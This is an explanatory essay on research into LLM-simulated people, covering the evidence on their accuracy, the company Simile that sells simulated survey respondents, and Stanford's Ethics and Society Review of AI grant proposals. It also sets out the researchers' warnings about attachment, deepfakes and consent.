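The evidence so far suggests that giving agents more information about each person reduces distortions but doesn't eliminate them. Garzón and colleagues simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. Agents given only demographics produced answers that clustered around the average. They also did too well on financial knowledge questions and rarely said "don't know". Giving them about 175 of each person's survey answers reduced both faults. In the study of 1,052 Americans, adding interviews and surveys reduced eight measured distortions by a median of 53.5 percent, but none disappeared. The simulated people's opinions still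 matched their ideology more closely than real people's do.

It's harder to judge from this kind of evidence how much a model's reasoning differs from a person's, because a matching answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Park and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand why richer information helps. They recommend using simulations to explore questions and study designs before collecting more human data, and don't claim that simulated people can replace real ones.

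### The strongest criticism, and a partial reply

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the toughest independent test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins", or simulations of particular people, from those people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation.

The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629. Twins given only demographics scored 0.746, and the difference could easily be chance. The full twins were slightly better at telling people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answers were only about as precise as those of ten real people.

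The critics didn't test Bernstein's interview-based agents, but they objected to the 2024 study because its data weren't public and outsiders couldn't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. The study also reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues did, but it calculated them across all of one person's answers. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people on each question, which is the comparison social scientists usually want.

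The 2026 version addresses some of these criticisms. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 that were too similar. Researchers can now access the survey responses for academic work, though the interviews remain private. Park and colleagues also repeated several of the critics' tests. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75 percent of the time and with the real person only 61 percent of the time. This was the problem Peng and colleagues had described. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the real person 73 percent of the time.

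That is good evidence that a simulation can capture an individual, at least on questions close to the information the model has about that person. It doesn't overturn the criticism, because the critics asked about new subjects, while Park and colleagues mostly used standard survey questions. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth its cost for predicting answers about exercise.

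*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion piece, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the surveys tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal.

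### What Simile sells

Simile, the company that Park, Liang and Bernstein co-founded, is turning this research into a product. Park told Latent Space that a client first describes the population it cares about, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile then recruits people from that population, pays them for their data and builds models of them. The client can survey the simulated people, show them competing advertisements or products, or hold a focus group with them. Some clients use the system to rehearse calls with investors.

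Simile trains its own model on interviews, records such as purchases, and experiments in which people's choices have real consequences, such as shopping in an online store and receiving what they buy. Park says ordinary models learn mostly from what people say online and their developers train them to be rational, whereas a good simulation has to make the same mistakes as the person it simulates. This training is a sensible response to the failure on economic games, but it doesn't show that Simile has solved the problem.

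The company's clients include Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront and the polling firm Gallup. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health used 400,000 simulated people in autumn 2025 to find out how to get patients to take their medicine. Daily Research News Online reports that CVS is also an investor through its venture arm, so its use of the simulations is weaker evidence than an unconnected client's would be.

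Simile raised two rounds of funding in 2026. Index Ventures led the first, a $100 million round that Simile announced in *The Simulation Company*. The investment firm Greenoaks led the second, which raised $200 million in July at a valuation of about $2 billion. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) describes the rounds as separate, so the total is $300 million.

Simile says its simulations are 85 to 99 percent accurate. The published study can't confirm this because it tested general-purpose models and a small fine-tuned one, not Simile's product, and the participants' consent rules out commercial use of their data. According to the study's disclosures, three of its authors co-founded Simile, a fourth owns shares in it, and they revised the study after the company was founded.

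Park still cites the 2024 study's 85 percent when explaining how Simile checks its work. He describes it as covering both attitudes and behaviour, although it came from survey answers. He also says that leading general-purpose models score about 50 to 60 percent on the general population and sometimes 20 to 30 percent on narrower groups, compared with a target of 85. The comparison is of little use unless he measured all of these the same way, since in the published results a general-purpose model given only people's demographics scores 60 percent on one measure and 76 percent on another.

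## What does he say researchers owe society?

When the Smallville team paid 100 people to judge how believable the characters were, an institutional review board (IRB) approved the consent form. It was not the board's job to consider whether simulated people might one day deceive real people or replace them. Under US guidance, IRBs are not supposed to consider the "possible long-range effects" of applying what a study finds.

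Many AI projects never reach an IRB. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021) that boards such as Stanford's don't count a project as research on human subjects if it studies an algorithm rather than human behaviour. A team could train a system to recommend who gets bail and publish it without anyone asking how it might affect defendants.

### An email about a rejected grant

As a remedy, Bernstein proposed making ethical review a condition of research funding. He got the idea from Debra Satz, a philosopher and the dean of Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences. They had both been on a grant application that failed, and she remarked in an email that IRBs focused on risks to human subjects rather than to society. In a Q&A published by the school, Bernstein recalls that her comment put into words an uncertainty he had felt throughout his career.

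He took the proposal to Margaret Levi, a political scientist who directed Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and had been pursuing similar goals in the social sciences. They pitched it to the leaders of Stanford HAI, who introduced them to David Magnus, a bioethicist with long experience of ethics review. Levi's centre coordinated the new process and its evaluation, and her colleagues Betsy Rajala and Quinn Waeiss did much of the work. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 with HAI's own grant program.

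The group chose grants because most researchers need funding, and they apply for it while they can still change their data, partners and methods. Researchers can ignore a voluntary checklist, and conferences that ask about ethics do so once a paper is finished, when it is too late to change much.

### How a proposal gets through

In the first year, the process had four steps:

1. **Statement.** Applicants add about a page to their grant proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. Then they give general principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them.
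2. **Comments.** HAI picks the proposals it wants to fund on merit. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each of these, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and give a private score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned), and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
3. **Revision.** Some proposals pass immediately, and their authors simply receive the comments. Other applicants have to reply. The panel's chairs handle these exchanges, partly so that the reviewers can stay anonymous to their colleagues.
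4. **Release.** Once the panel is satisfied with the plan, it recommends the project to HAI, which keeps the final decision and releases the money.

The group added the second half of the statement after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

In one of the larger proposals, six professors wanted to build AI tutors and try them in schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and which students the training data would represent. It also saw a problem with rewarding the software for keeping students engaged over the long term. The software could score well by focusing on the students who were easiest to keep and neglecting those most likely to drop out, who often come from poorer families.

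The researchers promised to design the tutors assuming a teacher would be in the room. They put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of making the data representative, and agreed to test the system with diverse groups. They had no solution yet to the dropout problem, but said finding one was a goal of the research and they would consult experts on educational equity. The panel accepted this, so a project can pass if its researchers promise to work on a risk they haven't yet solved.

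### What the first year showed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It required replies from all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones, and eventually supported them all.

On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, the panel raised a risk that the applicants hadn't mentioned. Applicants worried most often about unrepresentative data, while panelists most often raised harm to particular groups. This is some of the best evidence for the ESR because it comes from the documents rather than from anyone's opinion of the process, but it doesn't show how serious the extra risks were.

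In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) report a survey of the researchers with seed grants. All respondents were willing to submit future projects to the ESR (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 100), and 58 percent felt it had influenced their project's design (37 to 77).

The percentages are consistent with 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence. Nobody from 12 of the 35 projects answered. If one person from each had replied that the ESR made no difference, the 58 percent would have fallen to about 39 percent. The confidence intervals don't account for these missing answers, because they cover only chance variation in a small sample.

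Some of the researchers counted as willing would submit again only if they had to. They made up 37 percent of those who hadn't had to revise anything, while everyone who had been through a revision said they would submit again voluntarily.

Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something they had changed because of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). One engineer's team, which was studying well-being in buildings, was rethinking its project to put privacy first. Five other researchers said the ESR had changed nothing in their design.

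The respondents had reasons to answer favorably, because HAI was paying for their research and the scheme's designers were asking the questions, although outsiders conducted the interviews. There was also no survey beforehand and no comparison group, so some researchers might have made the same changes anyway, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the ESR. The answers show that researchers found the process acceptable and that it probably changed some projects, but not whether any project went on to do less harm.

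Better evidence on ethics review is scarce elsewhere too. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) finds that earlier studies of ethics review at AI conferences didn't cover whether the reviews shaped the research.

### Red tape, scale and enforcement

Bernstein expected researchers to complain about red tape, but the survey surprised him. Many researchers wanted more guidance, so the second year's instructions listed common risks and ways to reduce them. One engineer did complain that several rounds of replies felt "a little bit like busy work" and too similar to an IRB. Bernstein and colleagues suggest more conversations and fewer written comments.

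Magnus thought scale would be the biggest challenge, because a faculty panel that can read 40 proposals can't read 400 or 4,000. The group proposed having staff or junior researchers screen proposals first, which they thought would roughly halve the professors' work.

The ESR has continued at HAI but hasn't grown much so far. In a November 2024 letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), published by Stanford HAI (2024), Bernstein and six co-authors wrote that the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, for more than $67 million of AI research. That is no more per year than in the pilot. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that 272 teams competed for its latest seed grants and 29 won. If the panel still reads only the proposals that HAI wants to fund, its workload has hardly changed.

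Bias was the most common risk, coming up in 80 percent of the reviewed projects. Deliberate misuse came up in 61 percent, worsening inequality in 60 percent and loss of privacy in 45 percent. One team wanted to predict how toxic new chemicals are, and realised from the examples in the ESR's instructions that someone could use the tool to develop poisons. The team offered to monitor its use, but the panel wanted more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and came back for help. The ESR then started work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

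Enforcement is a harder problem. In the first year, at least one panelist wanted to veto several projects, but all passed. Another team proposed to measure stress at work, and the panel asked how the design would guard against oppressive employers and governments. The researchers explained how they would protect their data, but not what would happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel settled for a promise to discuss privacy protections in every paper from the project, which does little to restrain an employer.

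Bernstein and his co-authors acknowledge that a panel this gentle could become "ethicswashing", a way of looking ethical without changing anything. They reply that the panel is meant to coach researchers, with refusal as a last resort, and they planned to use annual grant reports to check on projects later. According to the 2024 letter, the panel tells the funder when it thinks a project's risks outweigh its benefits. The letter doesn't give the number of times this has happened.

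HAI still requires the review. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) and *2026 Seed Grants* (2026) both ask for a one-page ESR statement and list the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. In the pilot interviews, an engineer worried that funders would add scientific merit and social good into a single score. The calls for proposals come fairly close to this, although they don't assign weights to the criteria.

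The group answers the objection that the ESR threatens academic freedom by saying that researchers can still look for money elsewhere. But that also lets researchers avoid the review, and a company that pays for its own research never faces it. Bernstein and his co-authors suggest that companies could attach a similar review to something they ration, such as permission to hire. In the 2024 letter, they urged the NSF to ask applicants about possible harms to society as well as benefits. That would extend the idea far beyond Stanford, but not to privately funded research.

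### Warnings about simulated people

Bernstein has also written, always with co-authors, about the risks of his own inventions. In the 2023 paper on Smallville, he, Park and their colleagues warned that people might form one-sided emotional attachments to generative agents. They proposed that agents should disclose that they are software and that developers should prevent inappropriate behavior, such as an agent returning a declaration of love. The second safeguard matters because, as they acknowledged, people get attached to programs even when they know they are dealing with software.

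They also worried about deepfakes, misinformation and persuasion tailored to one person. They proposed that platforms log what users put in and what the agents produce. Logging makes abusers easier to catch, which may deter some of them, but it can't prevent abuse, and it doesn't help when people run agents on their own computers. The team hoped that the effort of building such a system, which had taken them about a year, would discourage some of these people, but publishing the design makes it easier for others to build one.

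They recommended following established design guidelines to deal with mistakes, such as a household system misjudging what its owner wants. They limited the danger in their own work by keeping the agents inside a video game.

Bernstein and his coauthors' firmest warning was that generative agents should never replace what real people have to say, whether in research or in product design. They said designers should use them only for early prototypes, when participants are hard to find, or to test ideas that would be difficult or risky to test on people.

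Two years later, Bernstein and his colleagues took a less absolute position in a policy brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Park, Zou et al., 2025). They warned against relying on simulations where accuracy is low or using them for purposes nobody has validated. They also asked policymakers to consider "bright-line rules" about how AI agents may simulate people, but didn't propose specific ones.

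Much of the brief is about the people whose interviews go into the simulations. A leak could expose sensitive details of their lives, and someone could manipulate an agent to attribute defamatory statements to a real person. The team therefore restricted access to its agents. It also proposed a log that would let participants see each use of their agent and withdraw permission. Funders could write such protections into their grant terms, much as HAI does with the ESR.

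None of these writings discusses whether advanced AI might escape human control or cause a catastrophe, so they don't show what Bernstein thinks about either risk.

### Selling simulated respondents

Simile's clients can survey simulated consumers "instead of running traditional market research", according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026). This looks very much like the substitution that Bernstein and his co-authors said should never happen.

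Neither Simile's launch statement nor Bernstein's own page addresses the 2023 warning. Simile comes closest to answering it when it argues for rehearsal, saying that pilots don't train with real passengers and surgeons don't practise on real people, while companies and governments try out big decisions on the public. This argument fits the exception for tests that would be risky with real people, but it doesn't fit ordinary product surveys well, since they are expensive and slow but rarely dangerous.

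A lot depends on how clients use the simulated answers. In a testimonial on Simile's site, Wealthfront's head of user research says simulated customers are useful for identifying areas for ongoing research, a use consistent with the 2023 paper. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park says that his main buyer at CVS could test only a limited number of questions on real people. Simulating answers to questions that CVS would never have asked anybody doesn't deprive real customers of a say, but they still haven't had one if CVS acts on those answers without checking them.

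The real people behind Simile's simulations provide some human input, but they give it before anyone has thought of the client's question. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) tested how much this matters. They interviewed office workers and other professionals about how they work, built an agent from each interview, and asked both the people and the agents to judge new AI product ideas. The agents roughly matched the overall spread of opinion but failed to reproduce the views of the individuals they were based on. These agents weren't Simile's, but companies buy Simile's agents for similar jobs.

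Gallup, Simile's partner, has set itself stricter limits. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter promise that Gallup won't use simulated answers in its published population estimates, let them replace real people in its tracking research, or present them as human. They also admit that the technology could erode public trust. Simile's other clients don't have to follow Gallup's rules.

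Consent may become harder to get as Simile grows. Park told Sequoia Capital that the company is discussing how to use the data its clients already hold, "in a responsible and ethical way", and mentioned CVS's 90 million customers. Someone who fills a prescription hasn't agreed in an interview to be simulated. In 2025, Bernstein and his co-authors proposed a log and a right to withdraw, which would give such customers some control. But investors fund this work, so no grant condition can require either.
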